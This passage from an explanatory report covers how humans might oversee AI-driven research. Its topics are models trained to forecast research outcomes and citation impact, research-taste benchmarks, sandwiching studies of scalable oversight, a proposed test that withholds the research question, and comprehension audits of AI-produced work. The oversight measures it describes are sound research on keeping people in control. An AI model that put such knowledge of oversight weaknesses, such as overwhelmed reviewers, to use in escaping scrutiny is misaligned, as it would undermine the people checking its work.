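If people judge proposals poorly, models might help them choose. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. With access to earlier papers, the trained model was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, while models without this training did about as well as guessing.

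The researchers also asked human experts to judge 45 of the pairs, with five voting on each. The majority was right on 48.9% of the pairs and the trained model on 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs. On 33 pairs drawn from the unpublished projects in the execution study, the model was right 21 times. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is only modest evidence that the model's skill carries over to new ideas.

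The model gives a verdict but no reasons a person could learn from. When the researchers trained it to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell back to chance. An overseer could rely on its track record without understanding what makes an idea promising. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar method to smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

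A high benchmark score doesn't make research important, so other researchers have used citations as a measure of value. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can expect over all future years:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations paper p receives in year t, and E is the expected value. Tong and colleagues trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to pick the paper in each pair with more citations. The best model was right 82.7% of the time. It did equally well on papers published in 2025, after the training period ended, so it had learned more than which older papers became famous.

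They then used one of these judges to train a model that proposes follow-up research. A panel of three other models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. But nobody carried out any of the ideas, and the execution study gives good reason to distrust ratings of untested ideas. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, also trained an idea generator on citation data, from more than 100,000 computer science papers. Their system is given a research goal and proposes only a way to pursue it.

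Citations show what other researchers found useful, but they also reflect fashion. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers receive few citations at first.

Several benchmarks from late 2026 test judgement within a project. In *rTaste* (2026), an agent receives a recent paper and its code, then proposes five cheap experiments. Before running them, it forecasts whether each result will reach a preset threshold. The forecasts can expose an agent that is confidently wrong or wastes its budget on experiments with obvious results. On average, teams of agents didn't propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model.

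*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' choice of experiments with that of human experts. In one part, models predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments, because a researcher who can foresee a result doesn't need to use computing power to get it. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) distinguishes forecasting what will happen from choosing what to do next, and has models choose between plausible directions for a project. In both benchmarks, the agent starts from a paper, task or project that somebody else selected.

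### Testing people who know less

People can't yet practise supervising superhuman research, but researchers can study overseers who know less than the available experts. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the vault example, proposed this in 2021, and it became known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, a model may know more medicine than most people but less than doctors. Non-experts try to get good answers with the model's help, and doctors judge how well they did.

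Anthropic tried a simple version in an early study of scalable oversight, published in 2022. Participants answered multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects and on long stories that they had little time to read, with answer keys in place of the experts. Those who could chat with an unreliable model did better than both people working alone and the model by itself.

Researchers can report the result as the share of the gap between unaided non-experts and experts that the model's help closes, which is similar to performance gap recovered.

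Bowkis and colleagues want to extend this approach to research. They suggest having a team of non-experts use agents to work on problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, while varying how the team divides and reviews the work. In another proposed test, one team hides errors in a collection of papers and a second team, also helped by agents, looks for them. This could measure how many errors reviewers miss, since the first team would know where they were.

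Most of these tests would still give the overseer the question. The proposal that comes closest to withholding it would give an agent the notes, code and meeting records of a finished project and test whether it can continue the work as well as people did. The agent would have to decide what to do next, but it could learn from the records what the project was about.

### A test that withholds the question

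Researchers could test posing and recognising together by hiding the question as well as the answer. The following design illustrates this, but no one has run it.

1. Experts choose 30 finished projects whose central question turned out to matter. They record each question and keep it secret.
2. A model whose training data ends before the projects began receives the papers and data that were available in each field at the time. The researchers ask it for nine problems worth working on, without naming a topic within the field.
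3. The researchers count how many of the 30 lists contain the secret question. This measures the model's ability to pose it.
4. If a list lacks the secret question, they add it, written in the same style as the others. If the question is already there, they add a problem that people tried and found unrewarding. Every list now has ten problems.
5. Non-experts choose the three most promising problems on each list, first alone and then with help from a critic or a debate. Experts who know how the field developed make their own choices.

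Someone choosing at random would include the secret question on 9 of the 30 lists. If non-experts included it on 11 lists alone and 20 with help, the help would have made them much better at recognising a question they hadn't been given. If they included it on 11 both times, better explanations of the answers might still help them, but they would need another way to choose problems.

The experts' choices matter because the model might propose something better than the question people pursued. Experts might miss it too, so the researchers would need to carry out a few unfamiliar proposals and have a new panel judge the results. Each project would take around a hundred hours, which would be expensive with human researchers, though agents could now do much of the work. The test would still favour questions that people eventually asked, and so would Clymer's proposal to train agents without recent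 research.

### Making people explain the work

People can also fail to recognise a flaw because they haven't looked. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm reviewers long before the work is beyond experts' understanding. It quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also reports an analysis of code changes at 224 organisations that develop open-source AI software. By June 2026, changes with signs of AI use received 36% as many human review comments per thousand lines as changes did in early 2024, before coding agents were common. Even changes with no sign of AI use received 46% as many.

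The proposed remedy is to test reviewers' understanding directly, because fewer comments don't prove that they understand less. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, those people would explain the work without AI help. They could divide the questions between them, but each important aspect would need an adequate answer from at least one of them.

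The standard depends on the subject. The team would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why they made their decisions, and to know the results well. They wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody can fully do that. If they failed, the lab would pause any release that depended on the work until they could show that they understood it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything.

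Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If a share f of a lab's projects would fail and the auditors choose n projects at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one in twenty would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits, so auditors would also look for warning signs, such as work that nobody seems to have reviewed.

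No lab has tried these audits yet. Teams might cram for the meeting, and auditors who depend on a lab for access or income might be reluctant to fail that lab. The audits would test whether people understand a project, not whether it was worth doing. A team could pass by clearly explaining why it had optimised a flawed measure of honesty, unless an auditor thought to question the measure.

A conference could instead ask for a video in which one of the authors explains the paper. This would be a weaker test than answering an auditor's questions, because the author could rehearse and a model could write the script. But it would give reviewers an explanation to start from, and authors might be reluctant to appear on video explaining a paper they don't understand.

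Both requirements could also hold back correct work that nobody understands yet. This would do little harm at a conference, since people attend to learn from one another and a computer-checked proof can be published elsewhere. It would do more harm at a lab that had to pause a useful safety method until its staff could explain it, especially if its competitors had no such rule.
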